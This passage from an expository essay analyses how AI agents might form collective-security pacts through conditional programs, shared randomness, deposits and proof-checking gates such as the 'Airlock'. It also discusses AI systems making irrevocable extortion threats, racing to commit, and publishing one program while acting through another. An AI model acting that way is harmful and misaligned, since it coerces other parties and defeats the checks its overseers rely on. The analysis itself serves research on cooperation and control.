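| Does nothing | Keeps cooperating | 11 |
| Punishes player 2 | Keeps cooperating | 8 |
| Does nothing | Defects in response | 8 |
| Punishes player 2 | Defects in response | 5 |

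Either response alone leaves player 2 with 8, which is still better than 6, so defecting is a mistake only if both responses occur. If player 1 punishes the wrong player while player 3 defects in response, the offender gets 11 and player 3 gets 5.

The two-player simulation program runs its opponent and copies the result, but with two opponents it cannot run both. If it cooperates outright with probability *e* = 0.1 and otherwise runs both, each run starts 1.8 further runs on average, those start 3.24, and so on. The chance that the process ever ends is at most one in nine. The program therefore has to pick one opponent at random to run.

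That doesn't give player 1 enough information. Suppose its program simulates player 2 and observes a defection. Player 2 may be the offender, or its program may have simulated player 3, found a defection there, and defected as punishment. Player 1's program observes the same action in both cases, although they call for opposite responses.

Simulating one player more often than the other doesn't solve the problem either. Player 3's withdrawal takes back at most 3 of the 5 that player 2 gains by defecting, so player 1 must take back at least 2 on average. A correct punishment takes 3 from player 2, and a mistaken one gives it 3. Correct punishments must therefore outnumber mistaken ones by at least two-thirds of all cases. To achieve this, player 1 would have to simulate player 2 far more often than player 3, but deterring player 3 requires the opposite.

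In some games, a program doesn't need to know who defected first. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the same paper, each cooperator gives all three players 1, and a defector keeps 2 for itself. A program that copies one randomly chosen player works here as long as *e* is at most 1/3. With *e* at 0.1, a constant defector gains 1 but loses 1.64, because it causes each of the others to defect about 82% of the time. Defection hurts all the other players equally, so the program doesn't need to single out the right one. Collective security is closer to the harder game, because sanctions are aimed at a particular target.

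### Replaying the same history

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having every program construct the same record of who did what, and when. All the programs receive one shared, endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program then goes through these steps:

1. Count the numbers on the list before the first one below *e*. This count is the program's time step.
2. If the count is 0, make the opening move, which here is to cooperate.
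3. Otherwise, run all the programs, including itself, at every earlier time step. To put a program at an earlier step, pass it the same list with one or more numbers cut from the front.
4. Read the record from the beginning. If nobody has defected, cooperate. If somebody has, punish whoever defected first.

Suppose *e* is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The count is 2. Each program first runs all three programs on the list that begins with 0.04 (time step 0), then on the list that begins with 0.35 (time step 1). If player 2's program always defects, the record shows player 2 defecting at step 0 and player 3 defecting only at step 1, so player 2 is the first offender. Player 1 moves 3 away from player 2, player 3 withdraws its cooperation, and player 2 gets 5.

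The defector escapes punishment only when the count is 0, which happens 10% of the time. It gets 11 if it escapes and 5 if it is punished, so its average is 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.6, less than the 6 it would have got by cooperating.

A shortened random list looks like any other random list, so a program's input doesn't reveal whether it is running in a simulation or the real encounter. A program could try to spoil the record by basing its move on a private random draw. The design records such a move as a blank, which the other programs can treat as an offence.

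The replay would be far too slow if each program reran every simulation. With ten programs and *e* at 0.1, the average time step is 9, and a program at that step would trigger more than two billion runs. Most of these are duplicates, so a program that stores and reuses each result needs only 90 runs.

Cooper and colleagues use these programs to prove a folk theorem, which states that players can sustain in equilibrium any possible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to. Tennenholtz's result for exact-copy programs is also a folk theorem, but it relies on programs that defect if another program's code contains even one extra space.

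In the three-player game, the others can hold player 1 down to 0 and players 2 and 3 down to 5 each, so a pact that gives each player 6 is sustainable. It would still be sustainable if player 1 also took 3 from player 2 a quarter of the time and gave it to player 3. The payoffs would then be 6, 5.25 and 6.75, and player 2 would still do better by going along than by being held to 5. A folk theorem thus guarantees that a fair pact could hold, but not that the members would end up with one.

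### Punishing at the same moment

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to draw its own. It can still catch a defector, but independently of the others, so one member may punish while another does not. How much this matters depends on whether the punishments are cumulative.

In the three-player game, player 1's transfer takes 3 from the defector and player 3's withdrawal takes another 3, each regardless of whether the other happens. Each happens with probability at least 1 − *e*, so the defector gains 5 but loses at least 6(1 − *e*) on average. Full cooperation survives if *e* is below 1/6.

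In another of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with the gold gets 14 and leaves the honest ones with nothing. A pirate may also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a thief, but if two pirates each hire one, each of the three pirates gets 9, whatever the third has done. Punishment therefore works only if two pirates hire lawyers at the same time.

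With shared randomness they can do this, and cooperation is stable. Without it, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects three-quarters of the time. Each of the others independently detects this at most three-quarters of the time, so both hire a lawyer in only 9/16 of cases. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and averages 13 in the rest, since it gets 14 when it defects and 10 when it doesn't. Its average is then 10.75, which is more than the 10 it would get by cooperating. If the others punish by running off with gold themselves, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that learn about one another only through simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game.

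The effects of some real sanctions add up with each country that joins. A country that stops buying an aggressor's exports reduces the aggressor's income by its own share, whatever other buyers do. An oil embargo is more like the pirates' lawyers, because it achieves little unless all the main suppliers join at once.

Members of a pact could create shared randomness themselves. Each writes a random string of bits into its program, and the programs combine the strings so that each bit of the result is 1 if an odd number of members supplied a 1. The result is random even if only one member chooses its string at random, provided that the others choose theirs without seeing it. But a string of limited length allows only a limited number of time steps. A program at the last possible step could not be in a simulation, so it could defect safely. Long strings may make this flaw impractical to exploit,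 but Cooper and colleagues leave the question to later work.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use an outside signal instead. The signal gives all programs at the same depth of simulation the same random number, so they all stop together. The paper also allows members to have secrets, which matters for a pact because members need to know one another's strength. In its main example, a country can prove that its army is strong only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover its weak point. The country refuses, and the two sides go to war although both would have preferred a settlement.

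The proposed remedy is to make disclosure conditional too. A member reveals its private information only to members whose programs do the same and keep to the agreed actions. If one member deviates, the others share what they know among themselves, keep it from the deviator, and punish it as hard as they can. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for this arrangement. In their simulation-based version, a deviator can still gain, but only up to about 2% of the largest payoff in the game when *e* is 0.01. They also wrote that neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time had the transparency and ability to commit that the scheme requires.

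### How many absences can a pact of ten survive?

A pact of ten members shows how to choose the condition on which members act. Suppose that a member loses 3 points by acting against an attacker, and that its action gives every member, including itself, 1 point. If all ten act, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If one stays out, it gets 9 and the others get 6. If nobody acts, all get 0. However many others act, a member gets 2 more points by staying out, because it avoids losing 3 and gives up only the 1 that its own action would have brought it.

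The strictest rule is "I act only if all nine others are bound to act." If all ten members adopt it, they all act and each gets 7. A member that drops the rule stops everyone else from acting and gets 0. Staying out now lowers its payoff by 7 instead of raising it by 2, and nobody has to identify or punish it. As *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out, a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to a single joint one. Here, the ten commitments have the same effect as a treaty that comes into force only once all ten members have signed.

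The word "bound" matters in the rule because conditions on what others *do* can be circular, as Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) warn in *A commitment folk theorem*. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each promise to match the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit the promises. In their model, a commitment therefore responds to the other player's commitment and never to the resulting action, just as a program reads the other program's text. Each pair of commitments then has exactly one outcome.

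For any game between two players, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of such commitments that can sustain every possible pair of payoffs in which each player gets at least the lowest payoff the other could force on it. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without making one. The result extends to larger groups if the punishers can coordinate their random choices, as the pirates needed to do.

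They also note that the parties may fail to choose the same agreement because so many are possible, and they expect ordinary, non-binding talk to solve this. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a more practical objection, arguing that agents may be unable to reveal their commitments or source code, and that separately built commitments may be incompatible.

The all-nine rule is also fragile. If each member's system works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten work only 60% of the time. Even at 99% reliability, the pact fails about one time in ten. An attacker could stop all ten members by disabling or bribing one.

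A looser rule is "I act if at least eight others do." One member can now break down without stopping the rest. The pact works 91% of the time if each member is 95% reliable, and 99.6% of the time if each is 99% reliable. But the pact also works when one member stays out deliberately. That member gets 9 instead of 7, while the other nine get 6 each. None of the nine can do the same, because a second absence would stop everyone and leave all ten with 0.

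Each further absence that the rule allows makes room for another free-rider:

| Other members that must act | Absences the pact survives | Members that act once every free place is taken | Payoff for acting | Payoff for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

### A penalty for staying out

The members can keep the forgiving rule and remove the temptation by penalising anyone who stays out. The penalty has to exceed 2, because a lone abstainer gets 9 without a penalty and would get 7 by acting. If the members detect only 80% of abstainers, the penalty must exceed 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5.

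A member whose system breaks down would incur the same penalty as one that refused to act, unless the pact excuses genuine failures. But excusing them gives members a reason to fake failures. Penalising both may be better, since a member whose system fails 5% of the time would lose only 0.125 on average.

Something also has to enforce the penalty. If the other nine members must bear the burden of imposing it, second-order free-riding returns. The members could write the penalty into the same commitment, so that a program that fights attackers but spares abstainers counts as an abstainer itself. One rule then covers every level of shirking. But this rule works only if the members are bound by it, so the binding has to accomplish more.

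Members could instead pay a deposit in advance and lose it if they stay out. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) analyses such agreements, in which players decide before the game what each will lose by not taking the agreed action. Suitable losses make cooperation the only equilibrium. In the pact of ten, any loss above 2 does this, because acting is then better for each member whatever the others do. Conditional rules alone cannot make cooperation the only equilibrium, because everyone failing to act remains an equilibrium too, as mutual defection does between two programs.

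A deposit also simplifies enforcement, since taking money that a member has already handed over is easier than making that member fight. But a court, a bank or a smart contract (a program on a blockchain that moves money automatically when a condition is met) still has to hold the deposits where members can't reach them, and someone or something has to establish which members stayed out of the fight. Deposits give the pact no leverage over outsiders that never paid one.

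### Conditional commitments among people

Economists have tested both strict and forgiving rules in the laboratory. A computer carried out every commitment, so the experiments show whether people will use such rules, but not whether anything would make them keep their commitments outside the laboratory.

Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, tested an all-or-nothing rule on 96 students in Istanbul. The students played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each student received 20 points per round, and every point contributed to a common fund returned 0.4 points to each of the four. Contributing a point therefore returned 1.6 points to the group in total but left the contributor 0.6 points worse off. Each student could consent to an agreement that took effect only if all four consented. The agreement committed everyone to contribute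 all 20 points in half of the groups, and 10 points in the other half. If anyone refused, each student contributed an amount they had chosen separately.

About 80% of students consented at first under both versions. Under the full agreement, 10 of the 12 groups reached agreement in more than half of the rounds, compared with 5 under the half agreement. When a group agreed, each student earned 32 points a round in the full version and 26 in the half version. Students in groups that failed to agree averaged 21.8 and 23.7 points respectively, little more than the 20 they got by keeping everything.

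Some of those who refused the half agreement were not trying to free-ride, since they voluntarily offered more than 10 points. The researchers think they probably did this to signal that the group could do better. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a member that holds out for a better pact blocks the existing one, just as a free-rider would. The risk of a blocked pact also grows with the size of the group. If each member consents independently with a probability of 80%, a group of four agrees 41% of the time and a group of ten only 11%.

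Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested the forgiving kind of rule at Heidelberg University. The 195 participants played 20 rounds in groups of five. Each could keep 10 points or invest them, and every investment gave each of the five members 6 points. In some groups, participants chose whether to invest. In the others, they could make their investment conditional on a minimum number of other members investing, and the computer selected the largest set of investors whose conditions were all met.

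The theory predicted that groups with conditional offers would settle into one of two patterns. In the first, all five members invest, each on condition that the other four do. In the second, four members invest, each on condition that three others do, and the fifth free-rides. In that case each investor gets 24 points and the free-rider gets 34, similar to the nine and the one in the pact of ten.

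In the second half of the experiment, participants with conditional offers invested 93% of the time, compared with 60% without them. In each of the last four rounds, at least four of the five invested. An average of 93% also means that all five invested in well over half of the rounds, so free-riding was less common than the theory allowed. In a harder version, each participant had a 20% chance of getting nothing from the investments and didn't know who else was in that position. Participants who did benefit invested 81% of the time with conditional offers and 53% without. Investment declined over time in the groups without conditional offers but not in those with them.

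Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, call an offer unexploitable if it carries no risk for the person who makes it. If participants gradually improve their results using only such offers, the group can settle only on outcomes where nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, extended the scheme to offers of any size, such as contributing *x* if the total reaches *y*. A pact whose members differ in strength would need this flexibility, since a small member can't match a large one's effort.

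The harder version of Reischmann's experiment also showed that conditional rules can be fragile. Near the end, some participants in groups that were cooperating well tried to free-ride. The others' conditions then failed, and investment in those groups collapsed completely. The drop in the final rounds was therefore even larger than in the groups without conditional offers.

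## Joining, staying out and committing first

The rules for the pact of ten assumed that all ten agents were willing to be bound. But an agent can decline to bind itself, and it has a reason to do so if the pact benefits outsiders.

### The decision before the agreement

According to the Coase theorem, parties that can bargain freely and enforce their agreements at no cost will realize all the joint gains available to them. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that this leaves out an earlier decision. If agreements are voluntary, each party first decides alone whether to take part, and only those that do then bargain with one another and are bound by enforcement. The same objection applies to self-binding AI systems, because code that nobody can drop would supply the enforcement that the theorem assumes, but each system could still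 choose not to adopt it.

In the pact of ten, a member who acts loses 3 and gives everyone 1, including itself. Three members acting together would each get 3 − 3 = 0, the same as with no pact. The smallest pact worth having therefore has four members, who get 1 each, while the six outsiders get 4 each.

No agent in this arrangement gains by joining or leaving the pact. If one of the four members left, the other three would gain nothing by acting, and the former member would get 0 instead of 1. An outsider that joined would get 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 4. Larger pacts lose members if those who remain keep acting as long as it benefits them. In a pact of seven, for example, each member gets 4, but one that left would get 6. With a pact of four, the ten agents get 28 in total, compared with 70 if all had joined.

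It is also unclear which four should join. If all ten decide at the same moment, then in one equilibrium each joins with a probability of about 20%. Four or more then join only about 13% of the time, and each agent gets about 0.4 on average. Healy (2007) notes in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* that Dixit and Olson found that the chance of an efficient outcome in this kind of equilibrium falls as the group grows. Their model also has a fully efficient equilibrium, but even very small transaction costs can upset it.

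People do somewhat better than this in the laboratory. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* tested Dixit and Olson's game experimentally, and groups came closer to full efficiency than the theory predicted. But Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined a coalition when members had to do whatever was best for it as a whole.

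In *Not It*, McEvoy studied the order in which people decide whether to join a pact. Students in groups of ten had a minute to join or refuse, and could see how many others had already joined or refused. In theory the first to decide should refuse, because that leaves the burden to those who decide later. When a pact needed three members, one formed in 96% of trials, usually with more members than necessary. When contributing cost about twice as much and a pact needed six members, one formed in only 62%. In each of the first four positions in the order, at least half of the students refused, and 88% of the pacts that did form had exactly six members. Each member of such a pact gained about 3 experimental dollars, while each outsider gained 18. McEvoy could not tell whether the other groups failed to form a pact because six members were hard to assemble or because some students preferred no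 pact to one that rewarded free-riders.

### Waiting for everyone

One solution is to have the pact take effect only after all ten agents have joined. Each agent then gets 0 instead of 7 if it refuses, so it joins.

Requiring all ten agents to join works only if nine of them would really do nothing without the tenth. Suppose one agent irrevocably binds itself to stay out, and proves it to the others before they have bound themselves to anything. The nine get 0 if they insist on unanimity and 6 each if they form a smaller pact, so they form the smaller pact, and the agent that stayed out gets 9. If the nine had bound themselves to unanimity first, and the tenth had known this, it would have got 0 by staying out. Irrevocable commitment therefore helps whoever commits first, whether that is the pact or the free-rider.

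Other agents can also bind themselves to stay out. The second to do so gets 8 instead of 6 and leaves the eight members with 5 each. Once six have bound themselves, the remaining four members get 1 each and the six outsiders get 4 each, which is less than the 7 they would each have had in a full pact. If seven bind themselves at the same time, everyone gets 0.

A pact could also refuse to protect outsiders, which would make staying out dangerous. But Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, show that the power to exclude may not be enough to make everyone take part. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, so sharing it gives each a gain of 8. A poor cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. Suppose family A refuses to discuss the purchase. Family B then buys a cable alone, knowing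 that it can later sell A access for half of what access is worth to A. The good cable would leave B with 4 (24 − 32 + 12) and the poor one with 5 (20 − 25 + 10), so B buys the poor one. Family A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have gained by taking part.

Family B could deny Family A access, but it would rather have A's money. A pact's members might likewise rather admit a latecomer on easy terms than leave it unprotected. In Ellingsen and Paltseva's larger model, everyone joins at the start if the club can never sell access later. Self-binding could make a refusal to sell later credible, since founding members could commit never to offer latecomers better terms than their own.

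The cable example assumes that a family that refuses to hear offers cannot make one first, which Paltseva and Ellingsen call debatable. In their later model, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, bargaining between two parties is always efficient, but with more than two parties and voluntary participation, there are situations in which it never is. A pact of many members falls under the second case.

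Dixit and Olson's remedy was a form of coercion. In the pact of ten, a penalty of more than 2 for staying out would make a lone outsider join. But without a higher authority, the members would have to impose the penalty themselves. A pact formed to deter attacks would then be threatening agents that had not attacked anyone or agreed to anything.

### The race to commit

If the first agent to commit gains an advantage, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019) calls this a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem*. It arises among agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how they came to face a choice. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment when giving in is the better option, even if another agent made the commitment to exploit it. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The first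 to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other must then swerve, but they crash if both do it.

Whether an agent commits first, in Kokotajlo's sense, depends on what it has learned by then and only loosely on when it commits. An agent that commits before it has thought about the other's commitments cannot be swayed by them. If it kept thinking, it might discover a commitment that it would do best to yield to, so it has an incentive to stop thinking early. Agents as a group would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may make their most lasting decisions before they have learned much.

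Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying by different standards of fairness. Suppose they have 10 units of a resource to divide, of which the second system can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two shares, so each system gets 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system the same fraction of the most it could get. Here that fraction is two-thirds, so the shares are about 6.7 and 3.3. If the first system insists on 6.7 and the second on 5, their demands total 11.7 units. Each then counts the other as a bully, and their commitments require them to punish each other.

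This can happen even if neither system is reckless. If checking a commitment takes an hour, two systems that commit within an hour of each other are both bound before either knows about the other's commitment.

A possible defence is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. The second system could accept the demand for 6.7 with a probability slightly below 75%. The first would then get slightly less than 5 on average, so it would gain nothing by asking for more. The chance of a breakdown would also fall from 100% to about 25%. But this defence discourages only systems that take the response into account when they choose their demand. A system that bound itself to 6.7 earlier, without considering others' responses, will keep demanding it.

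*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 reply (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argued that a system can avoid being influenced if it doesn't simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Kokotajlo himself was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem. The theory does not show how often commitment races would occur, but a pact that depends on irrevocable commitments has to allow for them.

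### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Suppose an extortionist demands 2 from a victim and threatens to make the victim lose 5 if it refuses. Carrying out the threat would also lose the extortionist 1, so, like a guardian's threat to punish, it is believable only if the extortionist has visibly bound itself to carry it out. Once it has, the victim is better off giving up 2 than losing 5.

Kokotajlo expects advanced AI to make such commitments more easily than people can, because a system could alter its code to commit itself to lifelong retaliation. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against than humans, so they would risk less by threatening others.

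The victim can bind itself too. If the extortionist first learns that the victim will never pay, it gains nothing by making the threat. If both bind themselves before learning about the other, the victim loses 5 and the extortionist loses 1. If a guardian also automatically takes 5 from any attacker, at a loss of 1 to itself, the extortionist ends with −6, the victim with −5 and the guardian with −1. All three would prefer to stop, but their commitments prevent it. Automatic retaliation deters an automatic threat only if the extortionist knows about it before binding itself.

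Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* gives a reason to expect cooperative commitments to be easier than extortion. Checking what a complex AI system will do may take work from both sides, and a trading partner has a reason to help, whereas the target of a threat can refuse to look. If agents built a shared system to verify commitments, they could also forbid its use for extortion, just as courts will not enforce a kidnapper's contract to kill hostages.

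Leskelä points out that simple automatic devices are an exception. They are easy to understand without the owner's help and well suited to destruction, but often too crude for a complicated trade. This is a problem for collective security, because "strike back at any attacker" is also a simple destructive rule. If a pact simplifies its enforcement so that others can trust it, the same technique becomes more useful to extortionists.

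### Choosing between workable pacts

Even agents that all want a pact may fail to form one. Conditional programs can sustain many divisions of the gains, and each member prefers the division that favours it. Suppose the ten agents belong to two camps of five. Under pact A, members of the first camp get 8 each and members of the second get 6, because the second camp contributes more. Pact B reverses this. Each pact takes effect only if both camps bind themselves to it:

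| | Second camp chooses A | Second camp chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp chooses A | 8, 6 | 0, 0 |
| First camp chooses B | 0, 0 | 6, 8 |

Both camps would rather accept the less favourable pact than have none, so each has a reason to insist on its favourite in the hope that the other gives way. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each insists with probability 4/7. They fail to agree about 51% of the time, and each member gets about 3.4 on average, less than the 6 it would get under the less favourable pact.

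Equal shares are a natural compromise if the members are alike. If they differ in strength or in exposure to attack, they may disagree about whether equality means equal contributions or equal gains. Discussion can help, but each side also benefits from convincing the other that it will never give way.

### Softening the clash in advance

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the players' programs that leaves every player at least as well off as before, whatever programs they started with. It therefore avoids the question of which side should give way. The idea grew out of what the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* calls surrogate goals, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016. A potential victim adopts an extra goal that doesn't matter, such as keeping a worthless token, and responds to threats against the token as it would to real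 ones. An extortionist can then threaten the token instead, and if it carries out the threat, the victim loses nothing of value. The victim has to give in as often as before, since otherwise the extortionist would do better to threaten something the victim values.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed a general theory of safe Pareto improvements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs these improvements through renegotiation. Each program first computes what the original programs would have done. If they would have clashed, and both players have adopted the renegotiation clause, the programs switch to an outcome better for both.

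The two camps could add a clause under which a fair coin chooses the pact whenever their choices differ. Each member would then get 7 on average instead of 0. Insisting would be the best choice for both camps, because it yields 8 if the other gives way and 7 if it doesn't, whereas giving way yields at most 7. Both would therefore insist, and the coin toss would always result in a pact.

Renegotiation can also bring more agents into a pact. If four agents would otherwise act while six stayed out, all ten could act instead and get 7 each, which is better for everyone. But if a single agent has stayed out of a pact of nine and gets 9, the others would have to pay it to join. If each of the nine pays it 0.25, it gets 9.25 and they get 6.75 each, compared with 6 before. The agent that committed first keeps its advantage. If it has bound itself to stay out whatever anyone offers, the agents cannot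 make this deal.

These improvements are attractive mainly because they don't require agents to agree on what is fair or how a game should end. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) says that predicting which equilibrium players will reach is an unsolved and arguably unsolvable problem. It studies improvements made through commitments that others can verify afterwards by observing play, which may be easier than inspecting a program beforehand.

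Agents still have to adopt safe Pareto improvements in time. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) warns that AI systems, or the humans who direct them, could lock in commitments that rule out these improvements, or could weaken other parties' incentives to accept them. For example, an agent that raised its demands once a clash had become less harmful would give the other side a reason to reject the renegotiation clause. DiGiovanni's companion guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026), sets out how to test AI models for behaviour and reasoning that would block such improvements.

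### Sharing secrets on condition

Renegotiation addresses incompatible demands, but agents may also clash because they don't know each other's strength. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country goes to war rather than admit inspectors, because an inspection would show its rival where to strike. Without one, the rival knows only that the country's weak point is in one of two places. It doesn't risk a surprise attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. In many other situations, all agents who can prove their strength do so because rivals interpret silence as weakness, but here the strong country has a good reason to stay silent.

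Conditional disclosure removes that reason, because the rival's program must already be committed to the agreed settlement and therefore cannot use what it learns to attack. But checking that commitment by reading an agent's source code may reveal the agent's private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from that information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only what the commitments allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else.

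Agents that know everything about each other's strength can still fail to agree on which pact to adopt, because their programs need to aim at the same settlement or accept any of several fair ones. Developers would probably have to coordinate to ensure this.

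## What holds an AI system to its commitment, and how it can be got round

The theory of program games assumes that each player acts through the program it submitted. In practice, an AI system could publish one program and act through another, or its owner could switch it off when enforcement became expensive. Some mechanism has to connect the published commitment to the money, computers or weapons that would carry it out. Researchers have proposed mechanisms that differ in what they bind (an agent's actions, its property or its dispositions) and in whom the other members must trust.

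### A gate in front of every action

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, restrict what the agent can do rather than changing the agent itself. The agent runs inside a closed software environment called the Airlock, which is its only route to the outside world. For every action, such as making a payment, sending a document or booking a room, it must send the Airlock a request with a mathematical proof that the action keeps to the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and either performs the action or refuses it.

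Their main example is a travel contract. A family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange three nights in a hotel and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's fee of €300. Suppose the agent wants to book one night at the Hotel Aurora for €900:

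1. The Airlock reads the current state of affairs and shows the agent the part that the contract lets it see. The agent has spent nothing so far, and the Aurora has a recorded rating of 8.
2. The agent submits the request together with a proof.
3. The Airlock itself works out the statement that the proof has to establish. It derives this from the contract and from a model of the booking tool, which covers everything that could happen during the booking, including changes that other people cause in the meantime.
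4. A small checking program goes through the proof line by line. This is easy even if the proof was hard to find.
5. If the proof is correct, the Airlock makes the booking, reads the state of affairs again and adds the result to a log that both parties can see. If not, nothing happens, and the agent receives the reason.

Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* complies with the contract, and *D*(*s*, *s′*) that the action can lead from *s* to *s′*. For every compliant state *s* that fits what the agent can see, it must prove that *C*(*s′*) holds for every *s′* with *D*(*s*, *s′*), and that at least one such *s′* exists. Without that last requirement, an agent could request an action that the model doesn't cover, and it would be trivially true that every outcome complies because the model would contain no outcomes for that action.

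With €900 committed, a request to spend another €1,200 would fail because the total would reach €2,100. The contract sets no limit on any single booking, so the agent can divide the €2,000 as it likes. Other requests in the example turn out as follows:

| Request | What the agent would have to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Book the Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission but has no rating yet | It has a recorded rating of at least 7 | Refused |
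| Send the passport to an address that arrived in a fraudulent email | The recipient is the consulate | Refused |
| Collect the fee while the visa is pending | The agent has finished the job | Refused |
| Collect the fee once the visa has arrived | The agent has finished the job | The agency receives €300 without further approval from the family |

Both requests fail because the statements to be proved are false, so the Airlock does not have to detect the agency's self-interest or recognise the email as a fraud.

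Finding a proof takes time, and the world may change before the agent submits it. Each request therefore limits how many rounds of the Airlock's own routine may pass before the action runs, and expires once that limit is passed. The proof must hold for every state those rounds could produce. Schemes like this used to be too expensive because people had to write the proofs by hand, but AI systems can now write many of them.

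Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's protections hold at every moment from its start to its close, for any agent and any sequence of requests, even if the agent is hostile. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- The checking program accepts only true statements.
- The models include everything that the tools can actually do.
- The Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a compliant state and keeps it compliant between requests.
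- The Airlock runs its program as specified.
- Its records continue to describe the world correctly.
- Records that satisfy the clauses really do mean that the parties have the protection they wanted.
- The agent has no other way of acting on the world.

None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, so the other party no longer has to trust the agent. It must instead trust the people who wrote the checker and the models, and whoever runs the machine. It must also trust outside services such as banks to respect their stated limits. The theorem covers only one agent under one contract. A pact would need it to cover subcontracts between agents and several agents acting on shared resources, but the researchers leave both to a second paper.

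### Forbidding an act and compelling one

The gate can stop an agent from acting, but it cannot make the agent submit a request. In the pact of ten, a member gains 2 by staying out, and a member that submits no requests never breaches a ban. Ciliberto and colleagues state that their theorem does not imply that the Airlock will eventually carry out a pending request. A mechanism that checks each step can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which rule out bad events, and not liveness properties, which require good events to happen eventually.

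This limitation matters less for economic sanctions, because an embargo is a ban. Once a state was on the pact's list of aggressors, no member's agent could prove that selling it oil complied with the contract. In 1935 the League's members spared Italy's oil supply by leaving oil off their list of banned exports. If they had put their exports behind such gates, under a clause that banned all trade with an aggressor, they would have had to change the contract to keep selling Italy oil.

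A duty to send troops, money or fuel to the victim is harder to enforce. A pact could turn the duty into a ban, for example by forbidding a member to trade with anyone while its contribution is overdue. The member could still stay out, so the lost trade would have to be worth more than the 2 it gains by doing so.

The Airlock's own routine goes further by acting without a request from the agent. It regularly checks whether waiting longer could break a clause, and acts if so. In the travel contract, for example, it refunds the €300 shortly before the deadline. In a pact, a clause could require each member to send the victim a fixed sum within two days of an attack. If the agent still hadn't sent the money shortly before the deadline, the routine would send it.

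But before such a contract can start, somebody has to prove that the routine can keep every clause from any compliant state it might face. That proof is feasible for payments from money that the Airlock already holds. Nobody could prove it for the success of a naval blockade, which depends on what the enemy does, so the clause could require only that the ships set out. Even for payments, the theorem guarantees only that the routine starts by the deadline, so a bank could still fail to complete the transfer.

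The gate could also hold back a member that wants to help. An attacker tries to create situations that nobody foresaw, and a cautious model of them may allow so many outcomes that no proof of compliance exists, even for a defence that would have complied. Or a proof may exist but take too long to find. A pact that relied on a gate would therefore need very simple defence clauses. Simple clauses would also suit extortionists, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need extra approval before anyone can use an Airlock to enforce them.

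### Deposits and those who hold them

A smart contract that holds a member's deposit controls that property but not the member's conduct. It therefore avoids the difficulty of compelling an act, provided that the deposit is large enough and the contract takes it after a breach.

A deposit can separate a state that means to keep its promise from one that secretly plans to break it, because only a state that breaks its promise loses the deposit. The loss must be at least as large as what the state would gain by breaking the promise. An entrance fee would not work in the same way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In the paper's model, a state that secretly plans to break its promise gains more from being believed than an honest state does, so it would pay any fee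 that an honest state would pay.

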